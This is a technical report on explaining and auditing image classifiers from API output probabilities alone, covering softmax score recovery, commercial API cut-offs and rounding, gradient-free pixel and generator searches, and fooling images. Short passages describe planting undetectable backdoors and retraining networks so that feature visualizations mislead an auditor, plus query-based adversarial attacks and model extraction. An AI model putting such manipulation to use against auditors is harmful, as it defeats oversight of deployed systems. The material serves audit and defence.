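# Explaining an image classifier from its output probabilities alone: what can be recovered and at what cost

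## What it means to explain a classifier from its probabilities

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for each class, such as "goldfish" or "snorkel", on a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs by adjusting millions of internal numbers called weights. Much of the research uses classifiers for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose 2013 challenge version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Even when a trained network is accurate, it can be unclear what it responds to, because nobody wrote down the rule it applies. Explaining a classifier means recovering some of that rule in terms a person can check.

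Most methods for explaining an image classifier assume that the person has the network on their own machine. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the situation of an auditor who doesn't. A company sells image recognition through an API, an interface to which customers' programs send pictures. It keeps the weights, the training photographs and the network's intermediate computations to itself. The auditor can only make queries, each of which sends one picture of the auditor's choice and returns one number per class.

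Carnemolla and colleagues report that in ResNet-50, a widely used network, water, waves or marine animals often trigger the class "snorkel", more than the snorkel itself does. An auditor would like to discover facts like this, but has only the output probabilities to work from.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score S for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

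P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … + exp(S(C))]

Here c is the class in question, C is the number of classes, and P(c) is the class probability, which the auditor sees. For example, if the scores for three classes are 2 for snorkel, 1 for scuba diver and 0 for goldfish, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

If the scores for scuba diver and goldfish now each fall by one and the snorkel score stays the same, the snorkel probability rises to 0.84. A rising class probability can therefore mean more evidence for the class or less evidence for its rivals. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the raw score when they searched for images typical of a class. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the resulting pictures were poor. The auditor can't maximize the raw score, because that requires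 access to the network and the auditor gets only the probability.

### What counts as an explanation

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier will respond to certain inputs, which suits the auditor well. Its simplest example is a rule for a robin detector, "the output is yes exactly when the picture shows a robin". The rule's expected error measures how faithful it is. This rule is uninformative because its error is just the detector's own error rate, and it helps only someone who didn't know that the classifier was a robin detector. A better rule would be "adding water to the scene raises the snorkel probability".

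Fong and Vedaldi separate what a classifier has learned to do from how its internal mechanism does it, and they concentrate on the first question. An auditor who sees only output probabilities can investigate only that question. A rule's expected error also depends on the set of images over which it is calculated. A rule may hold for holiday photographs and fail for computer-generated scenes, so a claim that a rule is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the images.

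A local explanation is a rule about one picture and its close variants, such as "in this photograph, covering the goldfish's tail lowers the goldfish probability". A global explanation covers a whole class. Getting from local explanations to a global one is hard. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that features that matter globally may not matter for a given picture, and vice versa. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes importance maps for two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other, and asks whether anyone could tell from these how much ears matter for "cat". To judge that, someone would have to go through the pictures one by one and form an impression.

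Among global explanations, this report focuses on those expressed in words. A concept description is a word or short phrase for something visible that raises or lowers a class probability, such as "stripes" for zebra or "water" for snorkel. If the named thing is not part of the class, it is a spurious cue. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created a clear example by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Spurious cues are less clear when nobody has planted them. For example, Fong and Vedaldi found that blurring the spoon in a picture of chocolate sauce lowered the "chocolate sauce" probability more than blurring the jar of sauce. They looked through some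 of the ImageNet pictures for that class and seemed to find more spoons than jars.

The last term is activation maximization, the search for an input that makes a chosen output as large as possible. Simonyan and colleagues started with a blank image, held the weights fixed, and changed the pixels step by step to increase S(c) minus a penalty on large pixel values. The result is a composite of several aspects of the class. It is a global explanation of sorts because it isn't tied to any particular photograph. One can also search for a sentence, instead of pixels, whose illustration raises the class probability.

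### Three constraints

Gradients, internal features and data may each be unavailable. Papers tend to treat these restrictions together, but it is useful to separate them because the lack of each one rules out different tools.

*Gradient-free* means using no derivatives of the output with respect to the image or the weights. The gradient of a class score lists, for every pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass through the weights. Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a saliency map by taking the size of each derivative, keeping the largest value across the three colour channels, and drawing the result as brightness. Feature visualization, which is activation maximization applied to any neuron in the network, uses the same kind of derivative.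 Without gradients, an auditor can use neither tool, but can still alter an image and see how the probability changes, working by trial and error from one query to the next.

*Feature-free* means using no activations, the numbers that the network's inner layers compute on the way to the output. This rules out concept-vector methods, the best known of which is TCAV, by Kim and colleagues. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things (about 30 from a search engine can be enough) and a set of random pictures, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at some layer. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector for "striped" is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The user then takes a derivative to check whether the zebra score rises when the activations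 for a zebra photograph shift slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. Because any random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from one half.

TCAV produces a global explanation in the user's own terms, but the auditor can't run it because it requires activations and gradients. The auditor can still use queries to test the underlying question, such as whether stripes raise the zebra probability.

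Neuron labelling is the other method lost when only output probabilities are available. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels each neuron with a word. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and texts into lists of numbers, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The user supplies the network under study, a set of probing images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word. The user then records how strongly a neuron fires on each image, and the neuron gets the word whose scores across the images best match its firing. *CLIP-Dissect* labelled all neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

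CLIP-Dissect needs activations to label hidden neurons, so it cannot label them from output probabilities alone. Oikarinen and Weng also tested it on the final layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the correct label is known. There the activation is the class output itself, which an API returns after the softmax. A version of CLIP-Dissect should therefore be able to label whole classes using queries alone, but it would still need suitable images. When Oikarinen and Weng compared its labels for ResNet-50 with the true class names, on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, probing with ImageNet validation images gave 0.53 and probing with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images of other things, gave 0.37.

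The third constraint, *data-free*, means that the method uses only images it makes itself, with no training, validation or probing images. This rules out TCAV, which needs concept and class pictures, and any method that starts from a photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes a recent method that breaks all three constraints. It uses gradients to pick out influential neurons, works on their activations, and fits a mapping to CLIP using 20% of the ImageNet training set.

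The third constraint, that the auditor has no data, is easier to justify in some audits than in others. An API gives no access to gradients or features, and the company withholds its training data, but any interface that accepts generated images also accepts downloaded photographs. Oikarinen and Weng note that unlabelled pictures from the internet will do for probing. Working data-free can still make sense because the auditor may have no pictures resembling the training data, as with an unusual medical or industrial task, and because a fixed collection can only reveal cues that occur in it. "Data-free" describes only the auditor's position, since the image generators these methods rely on were trained on enormous collections of pictures.

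### LIME, SHAP and RISE are black-box methods

Access to a classifier is usually described as white-box (weights and data), grey-box (weights without data) or black-box (queries only). Authors use these terms loosely. Fong and Vedaldi have "black boxes" in their title, but their method finds the smallest region to blur with about 300 steps of gradient descent, which requires gradients that a query-only API doesn't provide.

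Carnemolla and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they write that LIME and SHAP "cannot operate in black-box settings" because they need more from the model than class probabilities. Both are well-known local methods that, like RISE, hide parts of a picture in many combinations and record how the output changes. The original papers clearly contradict this claim. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, define the function to explain as the probability of a class, or even a bare yes or no. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use only the model's input and output.

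The name SHAP can cause confusion because it covers a family of methods. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) present both Kernel SHAP, which explains any model through its outputs, and Deep SHAP, which passes values backwards through the layers of a network. Recent surveys follow the original descriptions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists Kernel SHAP as independent of the model's architecture, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes RISE as needing neither architecture nor gradients.

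These methods need a picture to explain, so they are black-box but not data-free. SHAP also needs something to replace the hidden parts, such as an average value or samples from a dataset. The methods are also local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose a few representative explained examples as a view of the whole model, but it requires a collection to choose from, and they left the version for images to future work. Many earlier methods could already work from probabilities, so what is new in UNBOX is that it gives a global account in words without being supplied any pictures.

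The table sorts the families by what they need.

| Method family | Weights or gradients | Activations | Images the user must supply | Are probabilities enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (Simonyan and colleagues) | Yes | No | The picture to explain | No |
| Blur mask found by gradient descent (Fong and Vedaldi) | Yes | No | The picture to explain | No |
| Activation maximization in pixels, by gradient (Simonyan and colleagues) | Yes | No | None, apart from an average training image | No |
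| Concept vectors (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Concept, random and class pictures | No |
| Neuron labelling (Oikarinen and Weng) | For hidden neurons | For hidden neurons | A probing set | Probably, for whole classes only |
| Text from influential neurons (Yamauchi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | The picture to explain and part of the training set | No |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE (Ribeiro and colleagues; Lundberg and Lee; Petsiuk and colleagues) | No | No | The picture to explain; for SHAP, also fill-in values | Yes |
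| Search in words with an image generator (Carnemolla and colleagues) | No | No | None | Yes |

### Three borrowed tools

The methods in the last row of the table, and several others, rely on large pretrained models unrelated to the classifier being audited.

A text-to-image diffusion model is a network that generates an image matching a given text by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. An auditor can use one to turn a guess in words, such as "waves and no people", into an image to query the classifier with. Carnemolla and colleagues use FLUX.1-schnell and run it for a single step per image, which is quick.

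A language model can serve as an optimizer. It receives the current description and a note on whether the last change raised or lowered the class probability, then writes a new description, which is not guaranteed to be better than the last. Carnemolla and colleagues take this idea from TextGrad, a 2024 system that uses written criticism in place of a gradient.

Vision-language models such as LLaVA take an image and write a caption or a list of what it contains, so they can name whatever recurs in the high-scoring images. But a captioning model has no connection to the classifier, and Yamauchi and colleagues warn that it describes what is visible, whether or not the classifier used it. They show the same failure in an older method that matches whole-image features to words, which returned "cushions" for a picture that the classifier had called a cat. Any word obtained this way has to be tested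 with a new query to the classifier before it is trusted.

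## Checking what the interface returns and what it can reveal

Before starting a search, an auditor should send a few ordinary pictures and record exactly what comes back. Carnemolla and colleagues assume a classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1 for every class, but a commercial API may return only the ten highest-scoring classes, the classes above a cut-off, or a single label.

### What three companies' services return

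Amazon and Google sell ready-made labelling services. They and Microsoft also host classifiers that customers train on their own pictures. All three return class names with the scores, but they shorten the list of classes in different ways.

According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, Amazon Rekognition's ready-made service returns up to 1,000 labels, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. By default it omits every label below 55, but the auditor can lower this cut-off. For classifiers that customers have trained, AWS's *DetectCustomLabels* states that a cut-off of 0 returns every label. If the auditor sets no cut-off, the service applies a separate one to each label, fixed during training, so it may omit one class at a confidence where it would return another.

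Google Cloud's ready-made Vision service returns ten labels unless the customer asks for a different number. Its documentation for customer-trained classifiers is slightly inconsistent about batch requests, in which the customer submits many pictures together. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models*, a classifier that puts each picture in a single class returns one label and its score, while a batch request returns scores for all categories. Google Cloud's *Get inferences from an image classification model* gives batch requests a default limit of ten categories. The customer can raise the limit, but according to *package params*, a copy of Google's parameter definitions, the model may return fewer categories than requested if the number is very high. An auditor of a 1,000-class model therefore has to request all 1,000 scores and count how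 many are returned.

Microsoft's *Custom Vision Prediction 3.1* specifies a list of predictions, each with a probability, a class name and an identifier.

The auditor can use class names to choose which pictures to try first, such as a picture of a snorkel for the class "snorkel". But whoever trains a custom classifier chooses its class names, and may choose unhelpful ones like "B17". The auditor is then in the situation Carnemolla and colleagues assume, where even the class definitions are unknown.

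### Scores that don't add up to 1

A "confidence" isn't necessarily a softmax probability. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 across all classes, but in Google Cloud's example, a picture of a street at night gets 0.873 for "Street", 0.852 for "Snapshot", 0.848 for "Town", 0.804 for "Night" and 0.713 for "Alley", which add up to 4.09. AWS gives an example with 98.5 for "lighthouse", 79.2 for "rock" and 75.1 for "sea", which add up to 252.8 rather than at most 100.

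Services like these appear to score each label separately, which makes sense because a picture can show a rock and the sea at once. If so, one label's probability cannot rise only because another label's score fell. A common way to convert a score S into a number P between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid function, P = 1 / [1 + exp(−S)]. If the service uses it without further adjustment, the auditor can recover the raw score as S = ln[P / (1 − P)].

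In another of AWS's examples, a picture of a tulip gets the same score, 99.0562, for "flower", "plant" and "tulip". Three separate calculations are unlikely to agree to four decimals, so if this is real output, the service probably copies one score to the related labels. An auditor looking for what raises the "plant" score might then find what raises the "tulip" score instead.

### Do repeated queries agree?

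The auditor should also send the same picture several times. Google Cloud lets a customer put two models behind one address and split the traffic between them, for example 20% to a new model and 80% to the old one. Identical queries could then return different probabilities, which the auditor could mistake for the effect of a change to the picture. If the service assigns each query at random, 20 repeats have about a 1% chance of missing the new model (0.8 to the power of 20 is 0.012). Values that fall into two tight clusters suggest two models. Slight scatter in the last decimals more likely comes from differences in arithmetic between machines, and the auditor should then ignore changes smaller than the scatter.

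A classifier can also change from one week to the next. AWS returns the model's version number in its reply and Microsoft returns an identifier for the training round, so the auditor can store the identifier with every result and repeat a few old queries if it changes.

The audit itself can cause such a change. Microsoft's *Call the Prediction API* explains that the service normally keeps submitted pictures so that the classifier's owner can add them to the training data later. To keep test pictures out of the next version, an auditor has to use the variants of the call that don't store them. AWS states that its call for customer-trained classifiers doesn't keep any data.

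### What a full set of probabilities reveals

Suppose the API does return a softmax probability for every class, with many decimals. In the softmax formula, every class has the same denominator, so it cancels when the auditor divides one probability by another:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(S(a)) / exp(S(b))

log[P(a) / P(b)] = S(a) − S(b)

The auditor therefore knows the difference between any two raw scores. In the earlier example, scores of 2 for snorkel, 1 for scuba diver and 0 for goldfish give probabilities of 0.66524, 0.24473 and 0.09003. The logarithms of 0.66524 / 0.24473 and 0.24473 / 0.09003 are both 1. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, so the auditor knows a picture's scores only up to a constant added to every class's score, and this constant may differ between pictures.

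This partly solves the problem that a class's probability can rise because other classes' scores fall. If the scuba diver score drops from 1 to 0 and nothing else changes, the snorkel probability rises from 0.67 to 0.79. The difference between the snorkel and goldfish scores is still 2, so the auditor can see that the scuba diver score moved relative to the other two. But if the scuba diver and goldfish scores both drop by 1, the output is the same as if the snorkel score had risen by 1.

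With many classes, a useful substitute for a class's raw score is that score minus the average score of all classes. An auditor can calculate it as log P(c) minus the average log probability across all classes. A single rival among 1,000 hardly affects that average. The substitute brings the auditor closer to the raw score that Simonyan and colleagues maximized, but it can't reproduce a shift common to all classes.

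If the API returns only one class's probability, the auditor can still calculate log[P(c) / (1 − P(c))]. This equals S(c) minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other classes' scores, so it measures the class's lead over all the others combined. These calculations assume that the company returns the plain softmax. Some companies may first divide the scores by a constant to make the probabilities better match the actual error rates, in which case the auditor recovers the score differences divided by that constant. The order of the classes and the direction of any change in a difference stay the same.

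### What saturation, cut-offs and rounding remove

Saturation is the flattening of the probability near 0 and 1. When a class's lead over its combined rivals grows from 0 to 2, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88. When the lead grows from 8 to 10, the probability rises only from 0.9997 to 0.99995. A search that relies on the probability would detect almost no change, although the lead grew by the same amount. The formula for the lead undoes the flattening if the probability is reported with enough decimals. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a lead above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1, so the lead can't be calculated from that number. An auditor who receives the full list can still calculate it from the rivals' probabilities, because this format can store numbers as small as about 10^−38 without losing relative precision.

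Cut-offs remove more information. If only the top ten classes come back, the auditor knows the score differences among those ten, but knows only that every other class has a probability no higher than the tenth. Under AWS's default cut-off of 55, a label that goes from 54 in one picture to 56 in the next is missing from the first result and present in the second. An auditor who records the missing value as 0 gets a jump of 56 points instead of 2. The right entry is "below 55". In a softmax classifier, a cut-off of 55% would hide even more, because at most one class can exceed one half, so the auditor would never see more than one class at a time.

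Rounding mostly affects small probabilities. With two decimals, the snorkel example becomes 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives score differences of 1.03 and 0.98 when both should be 1. That is accurate enough for most purposes. But a returned value of 0.01 can stand for anything from 0.005 to 0.015, a factor of three, and 0.00 means only "less than 0.005". Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most 200 classes can reach 0.005 on the same picture. A 1,000-class model would therefore return 0.00 for at least 800 classes on any picture the auditor sends.

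### What rounding would do to an UNBOX search

UNBOX searches for a description by having a language model rewrite it after each query, and it depends on small probabilities. It compares each new class probability with a running average of the earlier ones. Carnemolla and colleagues count a difference of more than 0.0001 as a change, and treat 0.01 as a score high enough for the program to save the description. The search starts from "a picture of a random object", which has little to do with most classes, so its first probabilities are likely to be very small.

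Here is an invented run in which every new description is better than the last.

| Query | True class probability | Trend at full precision | Value with two decimals | Trend after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | (start) | 0.00 | (start) |
| 2 | 0.0008 | Up | 0.00 | Flat |
| 3 | 0.0020 | Up | 0.00 | Flat |
| 4 | 0.0045 | Up | 0.00 | Flat |
| 5 | 0.0070 | Up | 0.01 | Up |

By the fourth query the probability is 15 times its starting value, but an API that rounds to two decimals has returned 0.00 every time. The language model has instructions to try a new subject or setting after three steps without change, so the search could abandon a description that was steadily improving. If the search does reach the fifth query, the rounded value of 0.01 meets the threshold for a high score, and the program saves a description whose true probability is below that threshold. The program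 also switches from requesting the largest edits to requesting the smallest, because the size of the edits depends on how far the score is below 0.01.

This is an inference from the published settings. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the classifiers on their own graphics processors, where full precision is available. In their examples, AWS shows four decimals on a scale from 0 to 100 and Google Cloud shows seven or eight on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also enough for such a search. With these two services, the cut-offs are more likely than the rounding to stop it.

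If the output is rounded but the class names are visible, an auditor may be able to skip the low range by starting from a picture of the named thing. Another option is to make many pictures from each description and measure the share that score above 0.00. That share rises as the description improves, even while most individual values stay at zero, but each step then takes many queries. Rounding also matters less when there are only two or three classes, because at least one of them always has a probability well above zero. In its search for biased subgroups, where the classifiers have few classes, UNBOX uses a threshold of 0.9 and starts from a description such as "a picture of a bird".

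### When only a label comes back

The least informative interface returns a label without a number. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb* that methods which alter an input and measure the effect on the output assume that the output is continuous and usually changes when a few features do. They see a particular problem with systems that answer yes or no to a question like "Is this a picture of a cat?" LIME can run on such answers, but if no combination of hidden patches changes the answer, it cannot identify which patches matter.

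Rawal and colleagues take a collection of unaltered inputs for which the system's answers are already on record, and fit a simple model that predicts the answers from the features, hiding random features during the fitting. They applied this to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model that they had instructed through its API to sort pet photographs into cats and dogs, and mapped the regions that best predicted each answer. The method needs no further queries, but it needs real inputs, so an auditor without data can't use it. Its maps also show only which features predict an answer, and those features may not cause it.

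When the interface returns only a label, an auditor who can generate pictures can use the share given a particular label in place of the missing probability. With 200 pictures for each of two descriptions, a difference between 50% and 60% labelled "snorkel" is about twice its standard error, so it is barely detectable. The auditor can also blend a picture labelled "snorkel" gradually into one labelled "scuba diver". Ten queries, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find, to within a thousandth of the full range, a point where the label changes. If the label changes directly from one class to the other, their scores are equal at that point. This is one of the few exact facts about the scores that labels alone can provide. Neither technique works for a class that never has the highest score.

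### What no number of queries can settle

Even a perfect interface gives the auditor the classifier's output only for the pictures sent. There are more than 10^362,000 possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. To say anything about the rest, the auditor must either assume that the classifier treats similar pictures similarly or draw the test pictures at random from a defined set. Random sampling supports claims about rates. For example, if 3,000 random holiday photographs all get the right class, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate on such photographs is below about 0.1%.

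But a low error rate leaves room for rare exceptions. If something that occurs in one photograph in a million changes the output, 3,000 random queries have a 99.7% chance of missing it. Deliberate tampering can be even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of querying will find. An ordinary spurious cue, such as water for "snorkel", is much easier to find because it occurs in many pictures of the class.

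Two descriptions may also fit the query results equally well, as "water" and "blue" do if every picture with water in it was also blue. In this case, the auditor can try to tell them apart by sending pictures with only one of the two, such as a muddy river and a blue wall.

An auditor can't use output probabilities to distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways, whatever pictures they submit. In a common type of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves the network's output the same for every picture. Two networks can differ far more than this and still return identical probabilities. An auditor can therefore test whether adding water to a picture raises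 the snorkel probability, but can't find out whether the network contains a neuron that responds to water.

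## Searching in pixels and what the missing gradient costs

The most direct way to find out what raises a class probability is to start with any image, change some pixels, query the classifier, and keep the change if the probability goes up. The gradient would show which pixels to change, but an auditor without the weights has to measure it with queries.

### Two queries for every pixel value

The usual way to measure a gradient from outputs is finite differences. Let f(x) be the quantity that the auditor wants to raise for an image x, such as the logarithm of the class probability. The auditor raises a single pixel value by a small amount h and queries, then lowers it by h from its original value and queries again:

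g(i) ≈ [f(x + h·e(i)) − f(x − h·e(i))] / (2h)

Here e(i) is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else, and g(i) is the estimated slope for that value. If f is −6.9070 with the pixel value raised by 0.01 and −6.9074 with it lowered by 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02. Measuring on both sides cancels most of the effect of curvature, so the error shrinks in proportion to h² instead of h.

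*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) counts the queries needed to estimate a gradient for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. The classifier's input has 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in total. Estimating the full gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries. At ten queries a second, one step would take the auditor about 15 hours. A search can need hundreds of steps, and 300 would take about six months.

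ZOO is designed to change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that people barely notice, but its ways of saving queries would work for an auditor too. The program measures the gradient for only 128 pixel values, using two queries for each, and updates only those. It can also search for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges and adds to the photograph. A full gradient for this pattern takes 6,144 queries, or about ten minutes at the same speed. If the pattern isn't enough, the program moves to 64 by 64 pixels and concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far.

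With a commercial API, rounding can also hide the slope. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so the smallest change it can hold is about 0.004. An auditor who saved the two altered images as ordinary files would send the same picture twice and measure a slope of zero. A larger h avoids this, but the effect of changing one pixel value may still be too small to show once the API rounds its output.

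### Random directions cost fewer queries and add noise

The auditor can also change every pixel value at once, in a random pattern u, and see whether f goes up or down. Averaging over m such patterns gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

g ≈ (1/m) × Σ d × [f(x + ε·u(i)) − f(x)] / ε × u(i)

The sum runs over the m patterns, each scaled to length 1, d is the number of pixel values, and ε is a small step. The estimate takes m + 1 queries, whatever the size of the image. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used one pattern at a time, so each estimate took two queries.

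The estimate is noisy because each pattern measures the slope in only one of d possible directions. When the number of patterns m is much smaller than d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically around √(m/d), where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 a right angle. For Inception-v3, the cosine is about 0.002 with one pattern and about 0.06 with a thousand, so nearly all of the estimate is irrelevant to f in both cases.

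The estimate is still useful because a pattern that lowers f enters the sum with a minus sign, so the estimate points in a direction that increases f. Truong and colleagues tested how much the sign matters when training a copy of a ten-class classifier. With single-pattern estimates, the copy reached 85% accuracy. When they reversed the estimate at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

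Random directions don't reduce the total number of queries much, however. On a smooth function with well-chosen step sizes, a step along one random pattern gains on average 1/d as much as a full-gradient step and takes about 1/d as many queries. The auditor can take a step after two queries instead of half a million, but needs far more steps. Reducing the total substantially requires a smaller d, meaning fewer numbers to search over.

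### High probabilities for unrecognizable images

An image that the auditor's queries find with a class probability of 0.99 may still be useless as an explanation. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave the classic demonstration, using an evolutionary algorithm that relied only on the network's outputs. Its main target was AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier that modern ones have since overtaken.

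Their program kept one champion image for each of the 1,000 classes. In each iteration it picked a champion at random, altered it at random, and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the champion of every class for which it had a higher probability. Each probability was an average over ten crops of the image, so scoring one image took ten passes through the network.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of representing an image. The first stored every pixel value separately and started from random noise. After 20,000 generations, the median probability across classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more, which looked like television static. The second used a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position with functions such as sine waves, so it tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, its median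 was 88.11%, about the same as for natural images, but people who didn't know the class couldn't recognize most of its images.

The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures, since people on a website called Picbreeder had produced some with the same kind of drawing network by picking the images they liked. The researchers' leading explanation for the unrecognizable images is that a classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes, while photographs occupy a small part of that space. An image far from any photograph can then lie deep inside the region for "starfish".

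A real gradient doesn't solve this problem. When Nguyen and colleagues used the gradient to increase the class probability instead, their images reached 99.99% but were again mostly unrecognizable. The problem has persisted. In more recent gradient experiments for *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) searched raw pixels only in small classifiers of handwritten digits, because they consider the results uninterpretable for larger networks.

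The evolved images do contain some information. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, the probability often fell a little. An auditor could guess from the starfish image that blue water matters, then test that guess with new queries. But people mostly spotted such features after learning the class name, when a resemblance is easy to find.

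Some of the patterns were also peculiar to one network. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images on one ImageNet network and tested them on a second that differed only in its random starting weights. The two gave the same top class for 64% of the images, but both gave a top probability of at least 99% for only 6%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreement on the top class fell to about 19%. So a pattern may reflect something that many classifiers learn about starfish, or a quirk of the one under audit. The auditor wants to know about quirks, but one that appears only in static is weak evidence of how the classifier treats photographs.

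A company could also plant a misleading image for the search to find. Bareeva and colleagues retrained networks so that gradient-based activation maximization would end at a picture they had chosen. They used a "tunnel" of artificial images running from the search's usual starting point to the chosen picture, and trained the network so that the slope throughout the tunnel led towards that picture. They also trained it to keep its old activations on ordinary images. In ResNet-50, the manipulated search produced a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball. They didn't test query-based searches, but a finite-difference search from the same starting point would probably follow the same slope. The trick depends on knowing where the search begins, so an auditor should start from several unusual images.

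### Searching an image generator's codes

An image generator can reduce the number of queries and unreadable results. The generator produces an image from a list of numbers called a latent code, and the auditor changes this code instead of the pixels. Most small changes to the code alter a shape, colour or texture, whereas most small changes to pixels only add noise.

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, tested a method of this kind called XDream. They had developed it to find images that make neurons fire in the visual cortex of monkeys, where no gradient is available either. In this study they applied it to units in image classifiers, including the output units that stand for classes.

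Their generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, a slightly modified AlexNet. That layer has 4,096 neurons, so a code has 4,096 numbers, compared with 268,203 pixel values for Inception-v3. The search runs as follows:

1. The program draws 20 random codes, and the generator turns each into an image.
2. The classifier returns the target unit's activation for each image.
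3. To make a new code, the program draws two parents from the 20. A code whose image scored one standard deviation higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to become a parent.
4. The new code takes half of its numbers from each parent. The program then adds random noise to half of the numbers.
5. After making 20 new codes, the program returns to the generator and repeats the cycle.

A full run of 500 rounds queries the classifier on 10,000 images. At ten queries a second, this takes 17 minutes, while estimating a single gradient in pixels by finite differences takes 15 hours.

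In one example, the search raised a CaffeNet output unit to an activation of 72.42, compared with a maximum of 40.55 across 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs. Most of the rise came early, and the activation leveled off near round 300. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the test on about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. For the vast majority, the search produced a higher activation than any ImageNet photograph did.

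The comparison with photographs doesn't show how much higher the activations would have been with backpropagation, so it doesn't measure the loss from searching without gradients. Two results give indirect evidence about that loss. In a simplified model whose best possible image was known in advance, XDream came very close to it in most cases. In real classifiers, starting from better images led to somewhat higher final activations in the later layers, which suggests that 10,000 images aren't always enough to reach the maximum.

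Xiao and Kreiman also compared three optimizers: the genetic algorithm described above, a finite-difference method that tries random directions in the space of codes, and natural evolution strategies, which shift a distribution of codes towards the higher-scoring ones. With exact outputs, the genetic algorithm was slightly worse than the other two in the later layers. When they added random noise to the outputs, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as the other two in every layer, while finite differences did worst and often failed to find a high-scoring image. The genetic algorithm is therefore the better choice for an auditor whose API returns slightly different probabilities for the same picture.

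The choice of search space mattered more. Searching pixel values directly worked poorly in most layers, including the output layer. Generators based on CaffeNet's middle and later layers mostly did about equally well.

XDream had an advantage over a real audit because it used the class outputs before the softmax, which an API doesn't provide. An auditor with the full list of probabilities can use the substitute for raw scores described earlier, but rounding could hide the early progress of this search too.

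The generator also adds features of its own to the images. The search can find only images that the generator can produce, and the generator's training determines which colours, textures and combinations it produces easily. If it nearly always puts snorkels in blue water, the winning snorkel image will contain blue water whether or not water raises the probability. An auditor can check for this by generating a few hundred images from random codes to see how often the feature appears, then querying the classifier with pairs of images with and without it. XDream's generator was trained on ImageNet, as were most of the classifiers in the test, so the published results give little evidence of how well it would work on X-rays or circuit boards.

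Even a successful search produces an image rather than a rule. The image for the class "loudspeaker" had loudspeaker-like features but showed no realistic object, and someone still has to describe those features in words. A generator that accepts text lets the auditor search over descriptions from the start.

### Training a copy and studying the copy

An auditor can also work around the missing gradient by training a new network to imitate the classifier. The auditor owns the copy, so they can use its gradients and activations and apply any white-box method to it. Security researchers call this model extraction and usually study it as a form of theft.

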